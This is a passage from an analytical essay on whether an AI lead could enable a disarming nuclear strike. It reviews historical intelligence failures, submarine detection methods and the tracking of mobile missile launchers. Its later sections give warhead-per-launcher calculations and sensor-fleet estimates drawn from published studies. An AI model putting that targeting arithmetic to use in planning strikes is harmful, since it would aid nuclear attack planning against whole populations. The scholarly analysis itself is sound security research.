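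For the dry season of 1970–71, the US Air Force reported destroying or damaging more than 20,000 trucks, more than American officials thought North Vietnam possessed. Reconnaissance aircraft found far fewer wrecks, and airmen joked that a "great Laotian truck eater" removed them at night. The North Vietnamese built alternative roads, repaired damage quickly and reportedly played recordings of truck engines to the microphones. In spring 1972 they invaded the south with hundreds of tanks and heavy guns, many of which had come down the trail.

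Igloo White surely made the journey harder, and some supplies never arrived. But its operators could not tell how well it was working, because they counted a truck as destroyed based on a flash or fire seen from the air, at night and through trees.

### The Gulf War of 1991

Iraq had far less cover. After it invaded Kuwait, an American-led coalition used satellites, stealth aircraft, guided bombs and tanks with heat-sensing sights that worked through dust and darkness against it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that coalition aircraft flew an average of 2,500 missions a day and put the Iraqi air force out of action in ten days. The ground war lasted about 100 hours. The coalition's 795,000 troops defeated an army of hundreds of thousands and suffered 240 deaths.

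Aschenbrenner has this war in mind when he suggests that a lead of a few years in AI could be decisive. At the time, it seemed to prove that information and precision had transformed warfare. Stephen Biddle (1996) argues in *Victory Misunderstood* that they explain only part of the result. Six weeks of almost unopposed bombing in open desert destroyed about 48% of Iraq's tanks in the area, and less than 24% of the elite Republican Guard's. About 2,000 tanks were left. Many of their crews fought, and American and British ground forces destroyed them with hardly any losses. In the Battle of 73 Easting, three companies of American cavalry destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire.

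Biddle's explanation is that the Iraqis made mistakes that the new technology made unusually damaging. They parked tanks behind heaps of sand instead of digging them in. The heaps were visible from thousands of metres away on the flat ground and did not stop shells. Their forward posts also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. After weeks of bombing, many crews mistook the first explosions for another air raid and left their tanks for the shelters.

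Biddle tested this with a computer reconstruction of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which analysts could change one factor at a time and rerun the simulation.

| Iraqi mistakes | American technology | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Bad positions and no warning, as in reality | as in reality | 2 |
| Bad positions only | as in reality | about 2 |
| No warning only | as in reality | 5 |
| Neither | as in reality | almost 50 |
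| Bad positions and no warning | no heat-sensing sights or control of the air | 40 |

When the simulated Iraqis made neither mistake, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles even with all their technology. Biddle also cites evidence from the US Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, where a well-drilled force with simulated Soviet-type tanks almost always beat visiting American units with the newest tanks.

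But correcting only one of the two mistakes (second and third rows of the table) made almost no difference, because the attacker needed only one opening. Biddle concludes that the better the attacker's technology, the fewer mistakes a defender can safely make. The model covers one battle and only two of many possible mistakes, so its exact numbers deserve little weight. If the pattern holds, though, an attacker with superhuman AI might defeat a defender who gets nearly everything right.

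### The hunt for the Scuds

The hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, the part of the Gulf War most like a disarming strike, went much less well. Iraq was firing the ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the coalition badly wanted to stop it, mainly to keep Israel out of the war. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*, coalition aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets. American and British commandos also searched the western desert.

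Aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 80 mobile launchers, and commandos claimed around 20 more. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* reports that United Nations inspectors found no hard evidence after the war that air attacks had destroyed any launchers. Many of the supposed launchers were decoys or ordinary trucks.

Iraqi Scud crews hid during the day, moved at night and left quickly after firing. The Pentagon calculated that a launcher could be five miles away within ten minutes of firing, so an aircraft arriving then might have to search about 78 square miles. After 20 minutes at the same speed, the area would be four times as large. Pilots on patrol saw 42 Scud launches but located the launcher well enough to attack it only eight times.

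The Scud hunt probably did reduce Iraq's missile launches. GulfLINK (1996), a US Defense Department archive, credits it with cutting them from about five a day in the first ten days to one a day for the rest of the war. Crews who have to keep hiding have less time to fire, though part of the drop may have come from Iraq saving missiles. An 80% reduction was useful in a conventional war, but Stanley (2006) points out in *Attacking the Mobile Ballistic Missile Threat in the Post–Cold War Environment* that the remaining launches would have been catastrophic if the missiles had been nuclear. If even one Scud had carried a nuclear, chemical or biological warhead, he writes, nobody would remember the war as a coalition victory. Even a conventional warhead killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran three days before the ceasefire.

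Sensors are much better now than they were then. In *The First Gulf War Shows How Hard It Is*, Roblin lists improved radar and cameras, instant data links, and drones that can watch large areas for hours, but still expects even outdated launchers to be hard to eliminate.

### Kosovo and Ukraine

Eight years after the Scud hunt, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force its army out of Kosovo. NATO had drones, better satellite links and far more guided weapons than the coalition had used in 1991. The Yugoslav army dispersed its vehicles in woods, barns and villages, and put out decoys made of wood and plastic sheeting. At the end of the war, American officials said NATO had destroyed about 120 tanks. A review later that year put the number at 93. In May 2000 *Newsweek* obtained an internal US Air Force study in which investigators who searched the ground had confirmed only 14. They had found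 evidence for 58 of the 744 strikes on vehicles and guns that NATO had counted as successful.

The number of tanks destroyed has never been fully settled, because the Yugoslavs could have towed some wrecks away before the investigators arrived. Yugoslavia did give in, but the bombing of power stations and bridges, the loss of Russian support and the threat of invasion probably had more to do with it than the tank losses.

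In Ukraine both armies have had surveillance on a scale that nobody had in 1991 or 1999. Small drones watch the front day and night, and Ukraine also receives American satellite intelligence. A column of vehicles preparing to attack is likely to come under drone or artillery fire within minutes. Yet the front has mostly moved slowly. Ukraine's 2023 offensive stalled in minefields under Russian drones, and in 2024 Russia advanced almost everywhere but gained less than 1% of Ukraine's territory. Both armies adapted by digging in, jamming radio links and moving in groups of two or three soldiers.

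The war in Ukraine is weak evidence about information superiority, because neither side has had much of it. When both sides can see each other, the advantage goes to whichever can stay still and under cover, usually the defender. Constant surveillance has not prevented surprise either. In August 2024 Ukraine assembled thousands of troops near the border and invaded Russia's Kursk region before the Russian army reacted. The Russians had plenty of drones, but they apparently did not believe that Ukraine would attack there.

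### Force, concealment or information

Keegan, a British military historian, drew the most sceptical lesson from such cases in his book *Intelligence in War* (2003). Warner, in a review of the book, quotes his claim that "willpower always counts for more than foreknowledge". Keegan accepts that the better-informed side usually fights on better terms, but he thinks that force decides battles. According to another reviewer, Raymond Carr, Keegan attributes the German victory on Crete to the soldiers' almost mindless courage. Keegan also points out that slightly different decisions by two men at Midway would have left the American carriers burning.

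Warner, himself an intelligence officer, finds Keegan's argument reasonable but not very original. Elder thinks it misses the point, because without the code-breakers the Americans would not have been in position to get lucky. But Elder examines only five battles, not including Crete, and in all of them good intelligence preceded victory. They show that intelligence can be decisive, but not how often it is. A critical review from the Hoover Institution makes a better objection, that Keegan breaks each battle into so many small causes that no single one can ever look decisive.

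Keegan's argument also rests on an assumption that does not hold for nuclear forces. He writes that enemies who really seek battle will find each other, and that force then decides the outcome. But a missile submarine's crew tries to avoid battle, and a country with thousands of warheads already has more than enough force to destroy the submarine. The attacker lacks only its position, so information should matter much more than it did on Crete.

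In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle extended his account of the Gulf War to the twentieth century as a whole. He argues that since about 1918 firepower has been so deadly that armies survive only by reducing their exposure to it. They use cover and concealment, spread out, and advance in small groups while other troops fire to keep the enemy under cover. Armies that master these methods, which he calls the modern system, lose much less to better weapons than armies that don't. Kosovo and the slow pace of the war in Ukraine both fit his view well. Defence IQ's *Advanced ISR sensors and their impact on 'Military Power'* suggested in 2017 that his theory needed some reassessment because of newer sensors. Troops hidden from a pilot's view may still be detected by radar, heat sensors and software that compares every image with the previous one.

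Other writers took 1991 as the start of a revolution in military affairs, in which long-range precision strikes would dominate war and the struggle for information would replace the armoured breakthrough. Tomes (2004) describes how thoroughly these ideas spread through American strategic planning. In support of them, the Hoover review reports that by 2003 a tank had about a 90% chance of destroying another with a single round, up from at best 20% fifty years earlier. A satellite-guided bomb dropped from high altitude had about an 80% chance of hitting its target.

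The review adds the condition that the attacker must know where the target really is. This condition explains most of the difference between the successes and the disappointments. In 1991, the same air forces that wrecked Iraq's command centres, which were at fixed, known locations, could not prove that they had hit a single mobile launcher. Guided weapons had made targets easier to hit, so the main difficulty became finding them. An AI lead would therefore have to help find targets, and it is unclear how much of the past failure to do so came from a lack of reasoning ability.

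### A cleverer attacker and a stricter task

Much of the failure to exploit superior information in past wars came from human limits in interpreting it and acting on it. On Crete, one overworked general had to interpret Ultra without an intelligence staff. At Midway, most of the Hornet's aircraft kept flying in the wrong direction after one of their own squadrons had radioed that it had found the enemy. In Laos, people mistook flashes for burning trucks, and in Kosovo they mistook plastic sheeting for tanks. Superhuman AI could read every intercepted message as it arrived, compare thousands of images at once and tell each unit what the others had seen, so past results probably understate what an attacker with such help could do.

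Before the Gulf War, many of America's best analysts tried to predict coalition deaths, and Biddle reports that every published estimate was much too high. The closest was off by a factor of three and most by more than ten. Experts who had never seen such a large technological gap in a war badly underestimated its effect, and they could do so again.

Other failures had little to do with poor analysis. A better analyst could not have given Freyberg fighter aircraft or radios, and by 1943 there were too many U-boats for convoys to avoid. Reasoning alone could not have shown where a Scud launcher had gone after firing. Much of the best information also came from opponents' carelessness. German and Japanese operators made errors that let code-breakers read their messages, and the Iraqis marked their own positions with sand. Superhuman AI would find smaller errors and exploit them more fully,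 as Biddle's simulation suggests, but it would face crews who have trained for decades to hide from a superpower.

The standard of success is a harder problem. Israel's surprise attack on Egypt's airfields in June 1967, another of Elder's cases, was probably the most successful disarming strike in history. The Israelis knew the Egyptian pilots' daily routine well enough to arrive just after the dawn patrols landed.

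| Attack | Destroyed or disabled | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Midway, main dive-bomber attack | 3 of 4 carriers | 1 carrier, which fatally damaged the Yorktown |
| Israel against Egypt, first day | about two-thirds of combat aircraft | more than 100 aircraft |
| Iraq, six weeks of bombing | 48% of tanks | about 2,000 tanks |
| Iraq, mobile Scud launchers | none confirmed from the air | enough to fire until the last days of the war |

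Three of these four attacks were part of famous victories, but none destroyed close to 99% of its targets, the minimum an attacker would need against a few hundred nuclear launchers. The comparison is a little unfair, because these attackers were trying to win a war and had no reason to chase the last tank once the enemy could no longer resist effectively. Nobody has yet put a superpower's resources into destroying every one of a set of hidden targets, so history does not show that it is impossible, but the methods that won these wars were nowhere near good enough to do it.

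An attacker would also have to know whether it had succeeded. In Laos, Iraq and Kosovo, air forces greatly overestimated what they had destroyed because burning decoys or near misses looked like successful strikes from above. These errors mattered little because the air forces could keep bombing. But if a government believed it had destroyed all of a rival's nuclear launchers and was wrong by the same margin, the rival would retaliate with the launchers that survived. Better AI should reduce such errors, but its developers would need accurate examples of successful and failed strikes to train it, and wartime records include many reported kills that never happened.

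The British had to protect Ultra for years, so they often could not act on what they knew. A single disarming strike would be easier in this respect, because the attacker could use everything it knew at once and would not care what the enemy learned from it. Until the strike, however, the attacker would worry, as Churchill did, about losing access to the enemy's secrets. It could lose that access even if the enemy never detected it. Dönitz never discovered that the British were reading his messages, but as a general precaution he had each cipher machine modified, and this shut the British out for most of 1942 even though it added only one rotor.

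## Finding and tracking missile submarines

German U-boats revealed their positions by using their radios. A missile submarine on patrol receives orders but hardly ever transmits, so an attacker has to find it by its noise or by the small disturbance it makes in the sea. To prevent retaliation, the attacker would have to find every submarine at sea and strike them all at about the same time.

### From detection to destruction

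Hunting a missile submarine involves four separate tasks. Detecting it means picking out a signal from the background. Identifying it means working out that the signal comes from a missile submarine, and not from a whale, a decoy or an attack submarine (which hunts ships and other submarines). Tracking it means keeping an estimate of its position up to date. Destroying it means getting a weapon to that position in time.

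Nuclear weapons make submarines easier to destroy because they don't have to land very close. Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton depth charge can destroy a modern submarine 2.25 miles (3.6 km) away. Suppose a submarine moves at 10 km an hour and the weapons arrive half an hour after the last sighting. The submarine could be anywhere within 5 km of where it was seen, and four weapons would cover that area. If they arrived after three hours, the attacker would need about 80. An attacker can therefore use a rough position if it is recent.

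*Undersea nuclear forces* (Tom Stefanick, 2025) explains that making the software that analyses sensor data more sensitive means it misses fewer submarines but raises more false alarms. If 80,000 sensors each decided once a minute whether a submarine was nearby, they would make about 115 million decisions a day. Even a false alarm rate of one in a million would produce about 115 false alarms a day, when there may be only five real submarines. Tracking software can then link several false alarms into a plausible route for a submarine that doesn't exist.

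### What sensors can pick up

The passive sonar ranges in this table come from a Chinese naval study, cited by Stefanick, of how far away American systems could hear slow-moving Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait near Okinawa. The higher figure for active sonar is Pimpale's rough estimate.

| Method | Approximate reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar towed by a ship | 1 to 6 km | modern submarines are very quiet |
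| Large passive sonar array on the seabed | 5 to 63 km | it cannot follow the submarine |
| Active sonar | 3.5 to 5 km at high frequency, 50 to 100 km at low frequency | it reveals the hunter |
| Magnetic sensor | about 1 km | the signal fades very quickly with distance |
| Laser from the air or space | about 200 m below the surface | cloud blocks it |
| Radar from the air or space | surface effects only | slow, deep submarines hardly disturb the surface |

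Passive sonar only listens, so it does not reveal the hunter. It shows the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the hunter has to change position or compare directions from two places. The Chinese study found that the seabed array could detect a fast submarine up to 90 km away, so missile submarines have good reason to patrol slowly. At low speed they can be almost inaudible. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

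Cables can carry sound data from seabed microphones to the shore, and a newer method uses the cable itself as the microphone. A laser sends pulses of light along an optical fibre in the cable. Passing sound waves stretch the fibre slightly, which changes the light that scatters back. The method could use existing telecommunications cables, but they are less sensitive than purpose-built microphones, and it normally reaches only about 100 km from the laser.

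Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. But the submarine's crew can hear the pulse from much further away than the hunter can detect the echo, so it can leave before being found. One remedy is to place the transmitter and the receivers far apart, so that the crew knows where the transmitter is but not which receivers are listening.

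A submarine's steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Some people claim that new quantum sensors can detect this distortion from 6 km away. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so such a sensor would have to be 216 times more sensitive than one that works at 1 km. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* warns that most quantum prototypes are still too fragile for combat. Even with a 6 km range, searchers using aircraft or drones would need to know roughly where to look.

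Radar cannot penetrate far into seawater, but it can show patterns that a submarine's wake makes on the surface. Chinese simulations suggest that the chance of seeing these patterns drops sharply if the submarine is slow or deep, or if the wind is strong. Lasers can detect the hull itself, even when the submarine is stationary. CSIS's *Non Acoustic Submarine Detection* gives the present depth limit of lasers as 200 metres, though some people expect it to reach 500.

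Underwater drones can carry some of these sensors and follow a submarine after another system has found it. Their main problem is energy. A Chinese study calculated that a large drone with an advanced power system could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km an hour, which would take about 12 days. A nuclear-powered submarine can stay at sea for months. Diesel engines give drones more range but make them noisy.

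### How much ocean there is to search

The number of fixed sensors an attacker needs grows in proportion to the search area. As an illustration, if each sensor detected every submarine within 2 km, it would cover about 12.6 square km (π × 2²). Continuously watching 1 million square km would then take about 80,000 sensors, and watching 30 million square km would take about 2.4 million. Leaving no gaps would take about 20% more, because the circles would have to overlap.

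| Detection radius | Sensors for 1 million km² | Sensors for 3 million km² | Sensors for 30 million km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 80,000 | 240,000 | 2.4 million |
| 10 km | 3,200 | 9,500 | 95,000 |
| 50 km | 130 | 380 | 3,800 |

American missile submarines patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, mostly alone. Russia and China keep theirs mainly in protected waters near home, which strategists call bastions. Stefanick estimates each country's bastions at very roughly 3 million square kilometres. An attacker would have much less water to search there, but would have to search among the defender's ships, aircraft and sensors.

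Stefanick also calculates how long a search by attack submarines would take. He assumes ten American submarines are looking for five Russian or Chinese ones in 3 million square km. Each hunter moves at 10 km an hour and detects everything within 10 km, with no false alarms and no enemy interference. If the targets stayed still, the hunters could cover the area in 63 days. If the targets moved, it would take about 180 days to have a 95% chance of finding any particular one, because a submarine can enter water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of finding all five by then would be only about 77%.

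On the same assumptions, ten hunters would need about five years to have a 95% chance of finding a particular submarine in 30 million square km. They would also have to keep tracking each submarine they found while they looked for the rest.

Submarines are much easier to find if they have to pass through a narrow place. The Miyako Strait is about 250 km wide, so a single line of 63 sensors, each with a detection radius of 2 km, would span it. A real barrier would need more sensors, but still far fewer than an open ocean would. The US Navy owed much of its Cold War success against submarines to a barrier of this kind.

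### How the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines

Early Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so the Hotel- and Yankee-class submarines that carried them had to come close to the United States. Most sailed from the western Soviet Union and reached the Atlantic through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* describes how the US Navy took advantage of this with the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of microphones on the seabed.

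SOSUS relied on the way sound travels in deep water. Water gets colder with depth, which slows sound down, but further down the rising pressure speeds it up again. Sound bends towards the depth where it travels slowest, so much of it stays trapped there and can be heard hundreds of miles away.

The SOSUS network gave only a rough position for a Soviet submarine, but American attack submarines and patrol aircraft used it to decide where to search. An attack submarine would then follow the Soviet one, sometimes for its whole patrol. If it lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the target again. American submarines followed so closely that in 1970 alone they collided with their targets at least three times.

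In the 1970s the Soviet navy introduced the Delta class, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near Soviet ports. These submarines no longer had to pass through the gap, and Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them. The water there was also too shallow for sound to travel hundreds of miles.

The US Navy adapted by stationing attack submarines near Soviet ports to follow missile submarines as they left. Surveillance ships towed long lines of microphones closer to the bastions, and the navy developed sensor networks that it could lay at short notice. The Americans also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk and learned a great deal about patrol tactics and timing. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that he knew where every Soviet missile submarine was and had an attack submarine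 following each one at sea. He was confident that the navy could do "something quite serious" to the force at very short notice.

Jeremiah's recollection is strong evidence that the US Navy could track many Soviet submarines, but nobody tested whether it could have destroyed them all in time. Much of the intelligence remains classified, and Long and Green take no position on whether a disarming strike would have worked. The Soviet navy, which had spies inside the US Navy, apparently took the threat seriously.

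The American advantage shrank as Russian submarines became quieter. Stefanick cites assessments that the Akula class was about as hard to detect as America's Los Angeles class, and that the newest Russian submarines are nearly as quiet as American ones. China's are probably noisier, but a retired US Navy intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the navy could not be highly certain of finding Chinese submarines in a crisis. The navy also had fewer attack submarines to hunt with, 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985.

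### Why new technology may help the defender more

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years, mainly because sensors and drones work better for a defender near its own coast than for an attacker. The defender can connect its sensors to the shore by cable, recharge its drones nearby and use active sonar freely. The attacker has to operate in secret, with long supply lines, in waters where the defender may control the surface and the air.

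In a bastion, the hunter searches for the missile submarine while the defender's sensors search for the hunter. If each day the defender has a chance *a* of detecting the hunter and the hunter has a chance *b* of finding the submarine, the defender succeeds first with a probability of about *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the defender lays enough sensors to make *a* three times as large as *b*, the hunter has about a one in four chance of succeeding first. Even if the hunter does find the submarine first, the submarine can pass over friendly sensors, which will detect anything following it. The defender can also lay mines that it controls remotely.

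Decoys further slow the attacker's search. The Russian design bureau Rubin advertises an underwater drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and travel about 1,400 km. A decoy may only need to broadcast a recording of a real submarine, because shallow water filters out some of the high-frequency detail that would distinguish the recording from the submarine itself.

American submarines rely on distance for safety instead of protection. Stefanick considers a relay in which drones take turns following a submarine across 10 million square km. If each drone could signal to others up to 10 km away, the attacker would need one every 10 km, or about 100,000 in all, plus spares. But a signal that carries 10 km would probably alert the submarine. With quieter signals that carry only 1 km, the attacker would need 10 million drones.

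The defender can also attack the surveillance network. Erickson (2025) summarises articles by Chinese naval officers who want their navy to acquire equipment to destroy or disrupt American sensors in space, at sea and underwater. The officers expect that losing enough sensors could disable the whole system.

In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), Eli Sanchez also thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will be able to threaten missile submarines in the coming decades. He examined quantum sensors, advanced acoustic sensors, lasers, satellites and AI, and found that only AI analysis of passive sonar would help detect submarines, and only gradually. In the summary of an earlier talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he explains that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors do not address what currently limits detection, and that satellites and lasers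 would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future.

Sanchez bases his judgement of AI on results in the unclassified literature, which may understate what navies can do. During the Cold War, the physicist Richard Garwin, a leading expert, thought it inconceivable that a navy could secretly follow a whole fleet of missile submarines for long. The US Navy came much closer to doing so than he and most other outside experts believed.

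Some of Stefanick's assumptions also may not hold against a country with a large AI lead. He expects the two sides' sensors to improve at about the same pace, which would make the defender's advantage of being close to home decisive. He also focuses mainly on long crises and wars, in which an attacker has to track submarines for months, whereas a surprise attacker might need their positions for only an hour.

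### The case for transparent oceans

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that nuclear forces had become more vulnerable, partly because better sensors, data analysis and underwater drones were making submarines easier to find. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas challenged their article in *Correspondence: New Era or New Error?* (2018), which includes a reply from Lieber and Press. Pimpale notes that Lieber and Press did not analyse the submarine technologies in depth, and that Stefanick, who did, came to the opposite conclusion. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may well be right about two countries at a similar level, but thinks an AI lead could put one side many years ahead.

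Other experts also expect submarines to lose their cover. David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering, writes that the ocean is becoming "transparent to the eyes of machines". In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), a panel at the Australian National University concluded that the oceans would probably become transparent in most circumstances by the 2050s. However, a US government review quoted in *See-through seas* found no credible near-term threat to American missile submarines.

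Pimpale's forecast is for the mid-2030s, much earlier than the panel's. He imagines a large constellation of radar satellites that would search for wakes day and night, and a second constellation that would use lasers in clear weather. Drones would follow the submarines the satellites found. He concedes that no country can find all of a rival's submarines today and that no single method would be enough. But much of the work is software, and he thinks a country with a large enough AI lead could plausibly build the whole system in two to four years.

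Stefanick estimates that a satellite searching for submarines by laser would need a 2-kilowatt laser firing about 2,000 pulses a second, with at least three pulses hitting the submarine. If the pulses fell in the most efficient pattern, one satellite could scan roughly 1 square km a second. At that rate, scanning the whole Earth once a day would take about 6,000 satellites. A smaller search area would not reduce the number much, because satellites cannot hover over it. SpaceX already operates more communications satellites than that, so a fleet of this size is conceivable. But daily scans would not be enough to track a submarine, which could travel 240 km between them at 10 km an hour.

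Clouds are another obstacle. Pimpale suggests that the attacker could wait for a clear day, which is reasonable if only one submarine is at sea. If there are five in separate areas, each under cloud half the time, the sky will be clear over all five on only about one day a month. With 80% cloud cover, towards the upper end of the range for the Taiwan Strait, that would happen about once in eight and a half years. The submarines would also have to be shallow enough for the lasers to reach.

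Drones would have to fill these gaps, which is where cost matters most. If each drone cost $10 million, Stefanick's fleet of 100,000 would cost $1 trillion. If costs fell tenfold, as Pimpale predicts, the fleet would cost $100 billion, which the United States or China could afford. But lower costs would not make the drones' signals harder to hear.

Pimpale's case is much stronger for a surprise attack on China in peacetime, because an attacker who chose a day when all of China's missile submarines were in port would not have to search the ocean. The United States usually has eight to ten at sea, so an attacker would need nearly the whole system to work.

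The attacker might also decide that it could tolerate missing a submarine. Pimpale suggests that weapons in orbit could destroy it within minutes of its first launch, so only one or two missiles would get away. That seems optimistic, since a Soviet submarine launched 16 missiles in less than four minutes in a 1991 test.

His most speculative idea is to detect neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor gives off in huge numbers and that no shielding can stop. Almost all of them pass through detectors too, so the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan uses 50,000 tons of water to catch a few. A recent experiment, however, used a target of only 3 kg to detect neutrinos from a reactor. A detector 20 km from a reactor would also receive only a millionth as many neutrinos as one 20 metres away. Pimpale hopes that quantum effects could make detectors vastly more sensitive, but nobody knows whether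 this is physically possible.

### What AI could and could not improve

AI already helps navies combine acoustic clues from scores of scattered sensors, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Better AI could pick out fainter sounds. In open water, sound weakens roughly with the square of distance, so software that could recognise signals a tenth as strong would detect submarines about three times as far away. A fixed network would then need only about a tenth as many sensors to cover the same area.

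But conditions in the sea can easily cancel such a gain. Noise in the Barents Sea has recently been rising about tenfold per decade as shipping increases. Off Hainan Island, where China bases some of its missile submarines, a small change in direction can make a sound 100 to 1,000 times weaker. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) points out that warming is also changing how sound travels underwater, so software trained on old recordings may become less reliable.

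As with mobile launchers, AI might also narrow the search by learning the crews' habits, unless the crews choose their routes at random. Ruling out nine-tenths of a patrol area would reduce the number of sensors needed by as much as the tenfold improvement in hearing.

Combining different kinds of sensor could reduce false alarms. Suppose sonar, radar and magnetic sensors each raise a false alarm once in a thousand decisions. If their errors are independent, all three will raise a false alarm together only once in a billion decisions. But if each detects a real submarine half the time, all three will detect it only one time in eight. AI can do better than requiring a detection from all three, by weighing how strong each signal is and whether the signals are consistent with each other. It still needs at least one sensor close enough to pick up a signal.

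Better AI would help drones a great deal, because they have to avoid fishing nets, navigate under ice and follow a submarine for days without instructions. AI could also help design quieter motors and better batteries, though engineers would still have to build and test them. Pruet and colleagues mention research that uses AI to search for higher-temperature superconductors, which could make very sensitive magnetic sensors practical outside a laboratory, but they know of no confirmed breakthrough. Magnetic signals fade so quickly with distance that a sensor ten times more sensitive would reach only about twice as far.

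Noise limits how faint a submarine sound even superhuman AI could detect. Software can recover a signal somewhat weaker than the noise by combining many microphones or listening for longer, because the signal builds up while random noise partly cancels out. But the sea keeps distorting the sound, so beyond a certain point more microphones and time add very little. Tracking has a similar limit. Stefanick cites research showing that tracking software can lose its targets if false alarms become too dense, even with unlimited computing power. Superhuman AI might design better sensors and place them better, but if a submarine's sound has faded too far into the noise before it reaches them, the recordings will not contain enough information to locate it.

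## Finding and tracking mobile missile launchers

A mobile launcher is about as big as the largest trucks, and a good satellite camera can easily photograph it in the open. To protect it, the crew has to keep it under cover, move it unobserved, and drive far enough to make the last sighting useless. Russia has 198 ICBMs on such launchers and China has 132, so an attacker would have to find many more launchers than submarines.

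### How the launchers operate

In peacetime most launchers stay in garrison, in garages whose locations foreign intelligence services know well. Russian garages have sliding roofs, so crews can fire from inside. In a crisis, Russian regiments would disperse their launchers into the surrounding forests, along with command, communications and security vehicles. Some regiments also have a vehicle that erases the launchers' tracks and lays false ones.

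Chinese missile crews can move between garages, camouflaged sites and mountain tunnels. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, gathered details of their training from the Chinese press. In one exercise, crews began their patrol after a simulated nuclear attack, fitted warheads in bad weather on the fifth day and practised a launch on the eighth. Li also estimated from photographs that the DF-31, then China's new mobile ICBM, weighs about 56 tonnes with its launcher, just within the limit for ordinary Chinese roads. He suspects the designers gave up some range and explosive power to stay within that limit. In September 2024 a crew fired a newer version from Hainan Island about 7,000 miles into the Pacific, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Is China Prepared to Uncork the Nuclear Option?* (2024).

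Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, points out that no country has ever dispersed its whole mobile missile force. Doing so would show resolve, but it could also convince the enemy that war was coming and provoke an attack. Leaders might therefore wait too long to disperse, and an attacker that struck while every launcher was still in garrison would not have to track any of them.

### What each sensor can detect

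| Method | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Optical satellites | objects half a metre across or smaller | darkness and cloud block the view |
| Imaging radar satellites | stationary objects, at night and through cloud | the sharpest images cover only small areas |
| Moving-target radar satellites | vehicles in motion | a launcher disappears when it stops |
| Signals satellites | the position of a radio transmitter | crews can stay silent or use land lines |
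| Drones | close, continuous video | they have to enter defended airspace |
| Ground sensors | the sound or vibration of heavy vehicles | someone has to plant them by the right road |

Optical satellites can get usable pictures of a given place on land only about 30% of the time, according to Fetter and Sankaran (2024) in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. They checked a year of hourly weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases and found that all four were in clear daylight at the same time less than 1% of the time. An attacker who needs to observe a whole country at once therefore needs radar.

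Moving-target radar relies on the Doppler effect. A vehicle driving towards the satellite slightly raises the frequency of the radar echo, and one driving away lowers it. A vehicle moving at right angles to the beam does neither, so the radar cannot distinguish it from the ground.

Li examined an American plan for 21 radar satellites, each of which could observe a given place for up to 13 minutes before another took over. He calculated that a satellite would have less than a one in four chance of detecting a launcher on a road beside three-storey buildings, and almost no chance on a tree-lined road. A launcher driving in a straight line at right angles to the radar beam could disappear from the radar for 36 to 100 seconds. A turn could also hide it briefly, and if it turned at a busy junction, the radar operators might not know which vehicle they had been following.

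The US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites in 2007. Fetter and Sankaran report that it would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion over 20 years and produced sharp images of a given area only 20% to 40% of the time. Raising that share to 75% would have taken 88 satellites.

### What a delay costs the attacker

A launcher that can drive at 40 km/h in any direction could be anywhere within 20 km of its last known position after 30 minutes, an area of about 1,260 square km. After three minutes, the radius is 2 km and the area about 13 square km.

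Li uses a figure from American war planning, which is that a 100-kiloton warhead destroys a typical mobile launcher within 2.875 km, an area of about 26 square km. Because the areas overlap when several warheads are used, he counts only about 16.5 square km for each. He calculates that the attacker needs one warhead if the launcher has had three minutes to move and about 76 if it has had 30.

A launcher this heavy cannot cross most open country, so an attacker can mostly target roads, which cover much less area. When Li wrote, China averaged 0.17 km of standard road per square km, so 1,260 square km contained about 214 km of road. Each warhead covers up to 5.75 km of road, so the attacker would need 37 warheads instead of 76.

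| Time since last sighting | Area at 40 km/h | Warheads, any direction | Warheads, average Chinese roads | Warheads, a single road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 13 km² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 minutes | 270 km² | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 km² | 76 | 37 | 7 |
| 60 minutes | 5,030 km² | 304 | 149 | 14 |

Fetter and Sankaran give similar figures, based on Glaser and Fetter (2016). They estimate that destroying a launcher confined to one road would take from several to a dozen warheads, and that destroying one that can choose between roads or leave them would take at least several dozen.

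The delay includes the missile's flight, which Li assumes takes 14 minutes from a submarine 4,000 km away. AI cannot shorten the flight, but it can shorten the time that analysts and planners take. If the whole delay were 30 minutes and AI eliminated the 16 spent on analysis and orders, the attacker would need eight warheads per launcher on average roads instead of 37. For China's 132 launchers, the total would fall from about 4,900 to about 1,060. The United States has about 1,770 warheads on missiles or at bomber bases, so AI would make an otherwise impossible attack conceivable, though it would leave few warheads for silos and other targets.

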